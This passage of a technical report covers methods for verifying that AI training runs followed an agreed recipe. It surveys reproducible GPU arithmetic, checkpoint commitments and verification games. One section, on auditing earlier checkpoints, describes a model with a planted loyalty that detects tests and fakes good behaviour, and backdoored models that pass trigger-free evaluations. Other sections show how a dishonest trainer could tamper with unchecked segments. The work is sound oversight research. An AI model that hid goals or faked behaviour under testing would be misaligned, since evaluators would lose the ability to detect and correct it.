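A verifier who can copy everything else on that list may still lack the trainer's GPU model. Trainers tend to buy the newest chips, and an auditor may have only older ones. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh want clients to be able to use a non-profit or a competing training company as an auditor, and requiring an identical GPU would rule out many such auditors. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers rival governments that check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. These governments would probably insist on using their own machines.

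Cankaya also tested whether different GPU models give the same results, by running a 7-billion-parameter language model ten times on the same prompt on each of seven NVIDIA GPUs. Every GPU repeated its own results exactly. Two versions of the A100 agreed with each other, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. All other pairs gave different bits. The A100 and the A40 disagreed even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so a verifier can't assume that a chip of the same generation will reproduce a result. The test used a finished model, but training depends on the same kind of matrix multiplication.

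### How one product gives two answers

GPUs do most of this multiplication in matrix units, circuits that multiply two small tiles of numbers and add the result to a running total. NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores and AMD calls them Matrix Cores. They don't follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that the standard would require rounding at every step, which takes expensive circuitry. Matrix units instead add several products at once and round the total. With 16-bit inputs, the V100 of 2017 adds four products at a time and the A100 adds eight. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that no public document specifies this arithmetic, so manufacturers can change it from one generation to the next.

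Before adding, the unit lines the terms up by size, much as a person lines up decimal points in a column of figures. It keeps a fixed number of binary places below the leading digit of the largest term and cuts off the rest. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show the effect with the product of two short lists:

(65504, 1, −65504, 1) · (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) = 65504 + 0.001 − 65504 + 0.001

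The exact answer is 0.002. They report that an L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020.

One extra binary place can cause such a difference. The leading digit of 65504 is worth 2¹⁵. If the unit keeps 24 places below it, the smallest amount it can hold is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than this and is lost, so the total is 0. With 25 places, the smallest amount is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Each 0.001 is stored as 0.00098, and the total is 0.00195, which prints as 0.0020.

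The A100's result is puzzling, however. Badash and colleagues' own tests found 24 places on Ampere GPUs such as the A100 and 25 on the newer Hopper generation. They also found that Lovelace, the L40S's generation, works like Ampere. Based on these results, the matrix units of both the L40S and the A100 should return 0, and a Hopper GPU should return 0.0020. Perhaps the example names the wrong GPU, or the software on the A100 added the two large terms first.

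Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, concludes that no software setting can make different matrix units give the same results. A verifier whose GPU differs from the trainer's can still discard the digits in which the two machines' results differ, avoid matrix units, or emulate the trainer's unit in software.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh handle hardware differences by rounding. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of a result, so the trainer computes in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and rounds to 32-bit (FP32) after each layer, in both the forward and backward passes. The verifier does the same on another GPU. The rounding usually removes the digits that differ, so both parties continue from identical numbers.

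Rounding alone fails when a result falls close to the midpoint between two representable numbers. Suppose the smaller format holds only whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 7.4999 while the verifier's computes 7.5001. The trainer rounds down to 7 and the verifier rounds up to 8. The difference grows from 0.0002 to 1, and the next layer receives different inputs on the two machines.

The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions. In this case the log entry is "down", so the verifier also rounds down and gets 7. But copying every direction would cause errors. If the trainer gets 6.9999 and the verifier gets 7.0001, both round to 7 without the log, but the trainer rounds up, and a verifier who copied that direction would get 8. To prevent this, the trainer records a direction only when the result is further than some threshold from its rounded value, and writes "ignore" otherwise.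 This works only if the two GPUs' results always differ by less than twice the threshold and less than the gap between neighbouring rounded values. A threshold slightly above a quarter of the gap was enough for the layers that Srivastava and colleagues tested.

They tested the method on every pair of three NVIDIA GPUs: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch for 100 passes through its data, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. In every pairing, the trainer and the verifier ended with identical weights. Without the log, the weights diverged even when both sides rounded.

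With the same seed, PyTorch's random number generator gave identical lists on five types of GPU up to a length of 40,960. The T40, an older GPU, deviated at 40,961, and the RTX 2080 Ti deviated at 69,633. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

The main drawback is the size of the log. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After compression, a training step produced 91 to 96 megabytes of log for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. With 64 images per step, 100 passes through ResNet-50's 50,000 images take about 78,000 steps. At 91 megabytes per step, the log would take up roughly 7 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes.

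The verifier needs almost none of the log. For ResNet-50, it had to correct about 25 roundings per step out of roughly 456 million entries. When the trainer and verifier both rounded away five more bits, the verifier needed no corrections in either task. But nobody can yet predict which entries will matter, so the trainer has to keep them all.

| Time for one step | Without rounding or log | Trainer | Verifier |
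|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 s | 28 s | 31 s |
| GPT-2 | 8 s | 11 s | 13.5 s |

These increases probably understate the real slowdown. Each GPT-2 step covered only about 500 tokens, so 8 seconds is already extremely slow. The baseline may well include the slowdown from FP64, which a trainer who normally uses 16-bit numbers would also face.

Copying the trainer's decisions also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If the trainer knows which GPU the verifier will use and finds *n* roundings that the verifier would copy, it can choose among 2ⁿ different models, all of which would pass. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this is enough to plant a particular backdoor, because all of these models still come from the agreed data and settings. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1 on average, and changing the order of the data moved them by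 133. These results are reassuring about accidental differences, but they don't show what an attacker could do by deliberately choosing thousands of roundings, a question that Srivastava and colleagues leave open.

### Fixing the order on every device

RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, avoids the problem by making every device do the same additions in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how it multiplies matrices. Each number in the result is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute many of them in parallel without changing any bits of the result. But within each sum, a single thread adds the products in order from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, whose results otherwise vary between devices.

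This works only if each addition rounds the same way on all hardware. RepOps therefore supports only FP32, for which most GPUs follow IEEE 754. In effect, it doesn't use the matrix units, so Graziani's conclusion doesn't apply to it.

Arun and colleagues compared it with PyTorch's ordinary FP32 operations. Multiplying matrices with more than about a thousand rows and columns took about 35% longer on a T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. Multiplying 256 by 256 matrices took about 200% longer because there were too few separate sums to keep the GPU busy. The table gives the extra time for whole models. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

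| Task | T4 | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), running | 74% | 84% | – |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | – |
| Llama 1B, running | 218% | 58% | – |
| Llama 1B, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama 8B, running | – | – | 98% |
| Llama 8B, LoRA fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

The overhead depends heavily on the device. Training Llama 1B took 1.67 times as long on an A100 but 4.74 times as long on a T4, which has less memory and bandwidth. DistilBERT had high overhead on both, partly because it uses several operations that Arun and colleagues had not optimised.

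They argue that RepOps is better than recorded rounding because it needs no log and doesn't depend on GPU differences staying within the discarded digits. They also say that it works with lower precision. It doesn't need FP64, but it can't yet use the 16-bit and 8-bit formats in which developers train large models. According to Badash and colleagues, a GPU's matrix units are at least ten times faster than its ordinary cores for some calculations. A developer who gave up 16-bit training for RepOps would therefore probably lose much more than 67%.

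Both methods had only been tested on a single GPU. Open-1B has since extended reproducibility across types of hardware to a whole cluster.

### Reproducing the matrix unit on a CPU

Hawkeye leaves the trainer's run unchanged. Badash and colleagues used five tests to work out how NVIDIA's matrix units do arithmetic, feeding them 16 by 16 tiles and examining the outputs. They then wrote a program that repeats this arithmetic on a CPU.

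- **Order of addition.** They give some of the terms large values that cancel out, and make all the others tiny. If the unit adds that group together before anything else joins it, the large values vanish without a trace. Otherwise they swallow some of the tiny terms and change the result. Trying every possible group reveals the order.
- **Internal precision.** They compute 1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ with larger and larger *c*, until the last term disappears.
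- **Rounding.** They add a value slightly too fine for the unit to hold. On Ampere, 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ came back as 2⁻²⁴, so the unit cuts off the excess.
- **Normalisation.** They use products of 2.25 and −2.25 to see whether the unit rescales 2.25 to 1.125 × 2 before adding. Rescaling would cost a digit at the bottom, and a tiny third term would vanish. On Ampere it survived.
- **Subnormal numbers.** These are values too small for the format's normal representation, which carry fewer significant digits. The unit uses them as they are.

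On Ampere, the unit adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to the result. On Hopper, it adds the running total and all sixteen products at once, with one more binary place. The tests cover Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace GPUs and the number formats FP16, BF16 and 8-bit FP8. In 100,000 multiplications of random tiles, the program's results matched the GPU's in every bit. Badash and colleagues also report an exact match for matrices of 4,096 by 4,096.

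Other groups have built similar models. Khattak and Mikaitis cover eleven NVIDIA GPUs from the V100 to the B200, Xie and colleagues cover ten architectures including two from AMD, and Graziani covers three from AMD. Several groups have done this independently, which is good evidence that the approach works. But the models can only be tested on a sample of inputs, since even sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ different inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that earlier models contained errors that only random testing revealed. A remaining error like this could make an honest run fail the check.

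### How slow the CPU is

Badash and colleagues' program took between 40.6 seconds (for Hopper FP8) and 52.5 seconds (for Ampere BF16) to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. This involves about 137 billion operations, so the program performs roughly 3 billion per second.

Hawkeye is very slow for training. By a common estimate, a training step needs six operations per parameter per token. Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and used roughly 4.7 million tokens per step, so each step needed about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. At Hawkeye's speed, one processor would need about six months for a single step. A verifier with one H100 needs about 15 minutes using Open-1B's own tool.

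Badash and colleagues argue that a slow check can be acceptable because an auditor has to repeat a computation only once. They haven't optimised the program, and they suggest a GPU version that uses integer arithmetic. The work is easy to divide among many processors. For now, though, the program is practical only for checking individual multiplications.

Cankaya is more optimistic about CPUs, and estimates that spot checks on a service running a finished model with 100 billion active parameters would need from a few dozen to a few thousand server processors, depending on the length of the texts and the size of the sample. The estimate assumes that emulation makes a processor about ten times slower, which would still leave it running more than a trillion operations per second. That is several hundred times Hawkeye's measured speed. A server chip with 192 cores explains some of the gap, but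 the rest would have to come from better code.

### Beyond matrix multiplication

Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues leave attention, convolution and whole models to future work. Cankaya's CPU program goes further, repeating the entire forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

Repeating a run on different hardware meant copying many small details. NVIDIA GPUs compute exponentials and square roots with built-in tables, and the results can differ slightly from the correctly rounded values. Cankaya recorded the hardware's output for every possible input, so that the program can look it up without a GPU. In attention, the compiler merges one multiplication with the addition that follows, so the GPU rounds once, not twice as one would expect from the source code. Another operation adds numbers in an order that changes between versions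 of PyTorch.

On the A100, L40, L40S and H100, the program matched every number in the model's feed-forward blocks when the GPU used an open library of multiplication kernels. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared in an attention block, and it matched the complete model on short texts. The only mismatches came on the H100 with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library. For a text of 100 tokens, the program got 37.9% of the numbers in one multiplication wrong, because cuBLAS had switched to a kernel whose order of addition Cankaya hadn't worked out.

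Training adds the backward pass, the optimizer's update and the sums across GPUs, and Cankaya's program covers none of them. Emulating them is possible only if the trainer used deterministic kernels, and it also requires reproducing the kernels' order of addition in software. Neither Badash and colleagues nor Cankaya has done this for a full training step.

### Finding and enforcing the software's order

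The failure with cuBLAS suggests that a verifier needs to know more than which GPU the trainer used, contrary to what Hawkeye claims. Hawkeye's tests compare its results with kernels that Badash and colleagues wrote themselves. In a real run, the way a library like cuBLAS splits long sums also affects the bits of the result.

Yang and colleagues recovered these decisions for cuBLAS with a method that resembles Hawkeye's test for order. They filled a long sum with zeros, except for a tiny number at the start and an adjacent pair of large numbers, +1024 and −1024, later in the sum. If the pair falls in the same part of the sum as the tiny number, adding +1024 rounds the tiny number away and the result is zero. If the pair falls in a later part, it cancels separately and the result is the tiny number. In a sum of 576 products, the tiny number first reappeared when the pair was at position 192,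 so the first part was 192 products long. Moving the pair further along gave the next boundary and showed that the sum had three equal parts.

Kernels built to follow the recovered orders matched cuBLAS exactly on all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix sizes on a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU. The 60 mismatches came from a bug in cuBLAS that leaves out the last few products of some very long sums. Larger tests on the GB200 and the H100 also found no differences except those caused by the bug. For large multiplications, the matching kernels ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. Kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated without any constraint on order ran at 61% to 88%, so requiring an exact match added very little to the slowdown from not using NVIDIA's own code.

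A trainer can also fix the order of additions in advance. Yang and colleagues changed the compiler of Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, so that sums outside matrix multiplication always add neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. The order stays the same however the compiler spreads the numbers over threads. Of 27 kernels on the GB300 and H100, 19 ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order.

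Yang and colleagues' work complements Hawkeye. They compare kernels that run on the same GPU, so they don't need to know exactly how the matrix unit rounds. Hawkeye shows how it rounds, but not the order of operations a library will use. A verifier without the trainer's GPU needs to know both. Nobody has yet combined the two methods, and Yang and colleagues didn't have the resources to test theirs between different machines or in a training job. For attention, they describe the method only theoretically.

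### Who pays, and for how large a model

| Method | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the verifier | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding | FP64 arithmetic, 1.2 to 1.4 times the time, 18 to 96 MB of log per step | FP64 arithmetic, 1.3 to 1.7 times the time | GPT-2, 117 million parameters, fine-tuning |
| RepOps | FP32 arithmetic, 1.7 to 4.7 times the time for Llama 1B | The same | Llama 1B, training; Llama 8B, LoRA fine-tuning |
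| Hawkeye | A record of the GPU and kernels | 41 to 53 seconds per large multiplication | None, only single multiplications |
| Cankaya's emulator | The same kind of record | Emulation on CPUs | Qwen3-4B, forward pass only |
| Matching cuBLAS | None | Kernels at 50% to 100% of cuBLAS's speed | None, only single multiplications |

Recorded rounding and RepOps slow down every step of the trainer's run, including those nobody will check. A developer is unlikely to accept this for a large model unless forced to. Emulation adds almost no work for the trainer, and the verifier does extra work only for the steps it repeats. If the verifier repeats 1% of a run, it could use nearly 70 times the original computation on each of those steps before the total exceeded the extra computation from a 67% slowdown of the whole run. Hawkeye's current code is far over that limit, since it is thousands of times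 slower than a GPU.

Of the methods in the table, only those that place the burden on the trainer have reproduced actual training, and only on models that are tiny by current standards. To get an exact match on a frontier-scale run, a verifier still needs the same type of GPU as the trainer.

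## Recording a run so that it can be checked later

Even with the right GPUs, a verifier can't repeat a segment of training unless the trainer saved the state the segment started from. Comparing the re-run with the saved files also means little if the trainer could have changed those files since saving them. The trainer therefore has to keep a complete record and commit to its contents before anyone asks to see a particular part.

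### What the record holds

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, calls the record of a run a training transcript. It contains the settings, the ordered batches of data and a series of checkpoints that include the optimizer state. To reproduce the run bit for bit, a verifier also needs to know which software and hardware were used.

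| Part of the record | What the trainer keeps | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training state at the start | The full state, or a hash and a way to regenerate the state | Every segment |
| Batch order | The rule and seed that produce it, or a list of example numbers | Once, or every segment |
| Code and libraries | A copy of the software, including drivers and compiled kernels | At the start and after every change |
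| Machine layout | Which GPU held which part of the model and the batch | At the start and after every restart |
| Training state at the end | A hash | Every segment |

Only the checkpoints take up much space, apart from the training data itself.

A hash of the end state is enough if the verifier expects an exact match. If the verifier allows a tolerance, as in *SciCheck*, the trainer also has to keep the weights from that state.

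### Committing before the verifier chooses

Suppose the trainer tampered with segment 412 of 1,000, and the verifier asks to see that segment. If the trainer hasn't published any hashes, it can load the state at the start of the segment, run the steps honestly and present the result as the recorded end state. The verifier's re-run will match. The new end state doesn't match the start of segment 413, but the verifier didn't ask to see that segment. If the trainer had published a hash of every checkpoint beforehand, the hash of the honest result would not have matched the published one.

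The trainer must also be unable to predict which segments will be checked. *SciCheck* selects them with a random number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

Checks that begin during training can let the trainer work out which later segments will go unchecked. *SciCheck*'s test runs lasted 25 epochs (passes through the data), with a commitment planned after each epoch and ten segments to check in total. If the tenth draw falls in epoch 18, the trainer knows that nobody will check the last seven epochs and can fabricate them without risk. *SciCheck* suggests deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same small probability each time, so that the trainer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

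In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss the same leak in AFTUNE, their system for clients who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. They recommend that the client start checking only after the company has submitted all its commitments, since earlier checks can reveal how often and where the client looks. In a run that lasts months, waiting would delay the discovery of tampering by months, so independent draws seem better for such runs.

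The trainer can commit to some of the record before training starts. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, the model's owner publishes hashes of the initial model and the dataset, along with the training rules. Anyone with the data can then work out the batch schedule. Shavit argues for committing early because the trainer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it can't pick a false recipe to fit them.

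Shavit notes that early commitment is hard to extend to online reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist in advance. When a model learns from text that it generates during training, the trainer could save each batch and commit to it just before using it. This gives a weaker guarantee than early commitment does, because the trainer knows the current weights when it commits.

### A Merkle tree over four checkpoints

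A Merkle tree reduces all these hashes to one. In a toy example, the hash function combines two numbers, *a* and *b*, into the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*. Four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, have the hashes 12, 47, 31 and 58.

| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of A and B together | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| Hash of C and D together | 3 × 31 + 7 × 58 = 499 | 99 |
| Top hash | 3 × 65 + 7 × 99 = 888 | 88 |

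The trainer publishes only the top hash, 88. When the verifier later asks for checkpoint C, the trainer sends the file along with 58, the hash of D, and 65, the hash of A and B together. The verifier hashes the file and gets 31. Combining 31 with 58 gives 99, and combining 65 with 99 gives 88, the published hash, so the file is the checkpoint the trainer committed to.

If the trainer had altered C so that its hash became 32, the verifier would have got 2 and then 9, which doesn't match 88. The toy hash has only a hundred possible values, so a cheat could easily find other numbers that lead to 88. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

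The number of supporting hashes grows slowly, from ten (320 bytes) for a tree over a thousand checkpoints to twenty for a tree over a million. *OVIG* also includes each item's position in its hash, so a trainer can't pass off the checkpoint from step 4,000 as the one from step 5,000.

A thousand separate hashes would need only 32 kilobytes, so the hash tree is more useful when the record has many more parts. A trainer can build a smaller tree inside each checkpoint, with one hash for every block of weights. A verifier can then check one layer without loading the whole model. The trainer should hash the blocks in a fixed order that doesn't depend on which GPUs hold them. Otherwise, the same weights would produce a different hash after a restart on fewer machines.

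### Checking that the segments join up

Every segment can pass a re-run even if someone tampered with the model between segments. In the two-weight example, an honest segment ends with the weights (0.85, 1.95). Suppose the trainer then changes the second weight and records the next segment as starting from (0.85, 1.90). Both segments follow the recipe from their recorded starting points, so both re-runs match.

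The verifier has to check that each segment starts from the state where the previous one ended. The easiest way is to record one hash of the state at each boundary and use it for both segments. A run of 1,000 segments then needs 1,001 hashes.

*SciCheck* lists as a limitation that its protocol does not check whether the final model came from the recorded run. A scientist could commit to the segments of one run and submit the final model of another. *Training Witnesses* requires that the state after each step match the state before the next, that the verifier have the initial state, and that the final model appear in the record. Its program also signs each entry together with information about the previous one, so nobody can insert or remove entries unnoticed.

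For a model trained from scratch, Shavit proposes that the trainer generate the initial weights with a known random number generator and a short seed. The verifier can then generate the same weights and compare them with the trainer's. This also stops a trainer from reporting one long run as several short ones by passing off the weights each run produced as the random initial weights of the next. A fine-tuning run starts from an existing model, so Jin and colleagues require the company to publish that model's hash before it agrees on any job. The company then can't prepare a tampered starting model for a particular client.

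The released file often differs from the last training state, because developers leave out the optimizer values and may round the weights to a lower-precision format. Either change produces a different hash, so the verifier has to repeat the conversion from the committed final state and compare the result with the released file. The record also has to cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since edits made late in training are the most likely to remain in the released model.

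Rounding differences between machines don't affect the continuity check, because the verifier only compares recorded hashes and doesn't recompute anything. The comparison takes so little compute that a verifier can check every join in a run, even if it can re-run only a few segments.

### Storage for a trillion-parameter model

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, needs about 14 bytes per parameter in a typical setup. The program keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight (4 bytes), two 32-bit running values (8 bytes) and a 16-bit copy of the weight for fast computation (2 bytes). For a trillion parameters, this gives:

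- 14 terabytes for one checkpoint;
- 14 petabytes for a thousand checkpoints;
- 32 kilobytes for a thousand hashes.

The trainer can leave out the 16-bit copy and recreate it by rounding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits this copy and counts 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. It also lists incremental checkpoints of 5 to 20 gigabytes, which store only the parameters that changed. These would save little in full training with AdamW, which changes nearly every weight at every step.

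Trainers already save checkpoints so that they can recover from crashes. *Checkmate* (2025), which describes a system for saving the state after every step, gives the example of Llama 3 405B, trained on 16,000 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes. At that rate, a trillion-parameter run lasting 90 days would produce 4,320 checkpoints, or about 60 petabytes. Crash recovery requires only the latest few, so the extra cost of verification comes mostly from storing the rest.

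Keeping fewer checkpoints makes each segment longer. The table shows this trade-off for a 90-day run of 100,000 steps, assuming the verifier's cluster is as fast as the trainer's.

| Steps per segment | Checkpoints kept | Storage | Time to re-run one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 13 minutes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 2.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 22 hours |
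| 10,000 | 10 | 140 terabytes | 9 days |

*SciCheck* reduces storage by deleting most checkpoints soon after the trainer commits to them. At the end of each epoch, the trainer publishes a top hash, then learns which segments the verifier has drawn and keeps only those. For a network of about 300,000 parameters, this reduced peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes. Across all the networks tested, storage fell by a factor of 5 to 17. In the trillion-parameter run, the starting states of ten drawn segments would take up 140 terabytes, plus space for the checkpoints kept until the next draw.

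### Keeping the hashes and regenerating the states

A trainer can also hash the state more often than it saves it. Suppose it records a hash every 100 steps but keeps a full checkpoint only every 1,000, which takes 1.4 petabytes. The verifier picks steps 4,600 to 4,700 to check. The trainer loads the checkpoint from step 4,000, re-runs 600 steps and sends the state to the verifier. The verifier hashes this state, compares the hash with the one committed for step 4,600, and re-runs the next 100 steps.

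At the speed in the table, the trainer would spend 13 hours regenerating the state and the verifier would spend 2.2 hours checking the segment. The verifier doesn't have to trust the trainer's work, because any error in regenerating the state would change the state's hash. This method keeps the check short without storing every state.

AFTUNE uses this approach. For a 14-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues needed at most 13 to 40 seconds to regenerate a state, depending on how they divided the run. The approach works only if the trainer can repeat its own run exactly, since one different bit makes the regenerated state useless. If a layer has no deterministic version, AFTUNE saves that layer's state at every boundary instead. Trainers therefore have a reason to make training deterministic even if the verifier accepts results within a tolerance.

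### How long hashing takes

Arun and colleagues timed how long it took to hash the weights and Adam values of two models in FP32 on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. Llama 1B took about 2.5 seconds, and Llama 8B took about 15 seconds, or roughly 6.4 gigabytes per second. At the Llama 8B speed, one machine would need 36 minutes to hash a 14-terabyte checkpoint, but a thousand machines splitting it would need about 2 seconds.

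Jin and colleagues cut each block of numbers into small chunks, hash each chunk in a separate GPU thread, and then hash the list of results on the CPU. AFTUNE made fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower for a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to 36% slower for Llama 3.1 8B. Hashing was usually the largest part of the extra time. These runs used SGD, which is simpler than AdamW and has less to store. Switching to AdamW raised the overhead for Llama from 21% to 33% in one configuration.

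These percentages are high because AFTUNE records much more than checkpoints. At every step, it hashes the intermediate results that pass between groups of layers, so that a client can check a few layers at a time. In the AdamW test, recording added about 1.8 seconds to every eight training steps, which otherwise took about 5.4 seconds. If those 1.8 seconds were added only once every 100 steps, the overhead would be about 2.6%, or about 0.3% if once every 1,000 steps. In the Open-1B run, hashing the state after every step took about a fifth of the time.

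Some developers already hash weights for their own reasons. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large production runs in which several groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model. The training software periodically hashes the copies to confirm that they are bit-identical, which has exposed faulty hardware and subtle bugs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on computers around the world. Each machine that generates training text first compares the SHA-256 hash of its downloaded checkpoint with a hash from the training machines.

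Both checks suggest that regular hashing is practical in real training, though neither shows that the recipe produced the weights. The measured overheads come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the overhead for a trillion parameters is still an estimate.

### Finding the first wrong step

If two parties run the same recipe and get different top hashes, at least one of them made a mistake or cheated. A third party who cannot repeat the whole run may have to decide which one. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) solves this problem with a verification game. A solver submits a result, a challenger disputes it, and the two answer questions that narrow the dispute until judges with very little computing power can settle it.

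*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* adapts the game to training. An auditor repeats the run and builds a Merkle tree from checkpoints at the same intervals as the trainer's. If the top hashes differ, the parties compare the hashes one level down and follow the first branch that differs, continuing until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A trainer who does not reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

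For a run of 100,000 steps, suppose the trainer tampered with the step that leads from state 70,000 to state 70,001. The parties agree on the initial state and disagree on the final one. Each comparison halves the range:

| State compared | The parties' hashes | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Same | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 75,000 | Different | 50,000 to 75,000 |
| 62,500 | Same | 62,500 to 75,000 |
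| 68,750 | Same | 68,750 to 75,000 |
| 71,875 | Different | 68,750 to 71,875 |

Each comparison halves the number of steps that could contain the fault, so finding the faulty step in a run of up to 131,072 (2¹⁷) steps takes at most 17 comparisons. If the parties didn't hash every step during training, they have to repeat parts of the run to produce the hashes they compare. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a similar game for general computer programs, in which each party keeps a copy of the last state on which they agreed and starts each new comparison from that copy instead of the beginning of the run.

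Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, takes fewer rounds because hashes are small enough for each party to send a hundred at once. For the same run, the parties first compare hashes taken every 1,000 steps and find that the disagreement begins between steps 70,000 and 71,000. They re-run those 1,000 steps, compare hashes taken every 10 steps, and narrow the dispute to the steps between 70,000 and 70,010. Re-running these ten steps reveals the faulty one. In total, each party re-runs 1,010 steps, about 1% of the run.

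Arun and colleagues estimate that storing Llama 8B's FP32 weights at a hundred checkpoints per round takes a few terabytes. Storing twenty checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes, but the parties may have to repeat almost 6% of the run. Also saving Adam's two running values would triple the storage.

A single step of a large model is still too much for a small referee, so Verde also searches inside the step. It treats the step as a sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and records hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the parties disagree and handles it in one of three ways:

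- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee checks its hash against the starting checkpoint or against the earlier operation that produced it.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats that one operation.

According to Arun and colleagues, this reduces the referee's computation and communication by about a factor of 100. Verde builds each checkpoint's hash from the hashes of these operations, so a party can't change its account of the step once the search has started.

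The search depends on honest parties getting identical bits, which requires either matching hardware or software such as RepOps. Otherwise, the search may lead the referee to a harmless rounding difference.

### Why one party has to be honest

The search starts only if two results differ, so it can't catch a wrong result that all the parties submit. If all the parties are dishonest but submit different wrong results, Verde exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining party's result. Verde therefore guarantees a correct result only if at least one party is honest, but one is enough however many others cheat.

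*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), which proposes changes to Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, discusses how to stop checkers from approving results without checking them. The original system sometimes inserts a wrong result on purpose and rewards whoever finds it. The proposed version requires each party to mix a secret into its saved states before hashing them, so that no party can copy another's top hash.

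Rivals may be good candidates because each wants to expose the other's errors. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study a related setting in which two competing parties help a weaker one judge AI models. Their definition assumes that one of the two is honest, but they note that such protocols often seem to work when both are strategic and have opposing goals. They partly support this by pointing to real applications in which parties benefit from telling the truth. Using rivals wouldn't help if they shared an interest in hiding something.

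A second complete run at least doubles the computation, and few would pay for that with a frontier model. But a verifier who re-runs a single segment can use the same binary search. If the final states of a 1,000-step segment don't match, ten comparisons are enough to find the first step where the two versions differ, provided the trainer can regenerate the states in between.

### Auditing an earlier version of the model

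Old checkpoints are also useful to evaluators who suspect that a finished model is hiding something. To conceal a loyalty, a model has to detect tests and behave well throughout them. An earlier, less capable version may have the same loyalty but be worse at hiding it. In Banerjee's example of a year-long run, an attacker plants a loyalty in month nine and then trains the model to fake good behaviour. A checkpoint saved between these two steps might reveal the loyalty openly.

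A developer with something to hide could give the evaluators a cleaned-up checkpoint. If the developer committed to the original by publishing its hash during training, the evaluators can check whether the checkpoint they received matches it.

Evaluators can also look for the point in training at which the behaviour first appeared. If the behaviour persists once the model has acquired it, a binary search over a thousand checkpoints takes about ten evaluations. The evaluators can then examine the data and code for the segment where it appeared and re-run that segment. The search may mislead them if the behaviour comes and goes. Very early checkpoints may also be too weak to follow instructions, in which case the evaluators would need other tests.

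This approach is less promising for backdoors. A backdoored model needs no skill to pass a test that lacks the trigger, so an earlier version would probably pass just as easily. A clean result for an earlier version also doesn't show that the finished model is safe, because the finished model may have acquired the backdoor later.

Evaluators who only want to question an old version of the model need its weights but not its optimizer values. The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so a developer could keep a hundred old versions in 200 terabytes. The weights would need their own branch in each checkpoint's Merkle tree, so that evaluators could check them without the rest of the training state. A developer who deletes unselected checkpoints, as *SciCheck* proposes, would have to make an exception for these copies.

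## Re-running a random sample of segments

A verifier who re-ran every segment would need as much computation as the trainer. Re-running a few takes far less, and if the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will pick, it can't confine its cheating to the others. The protection depends mostly on how much of the run is false, so it is strong against large-scale fraud but weak against a single planted change.

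### From commitment to verdict

The check goes as follows:

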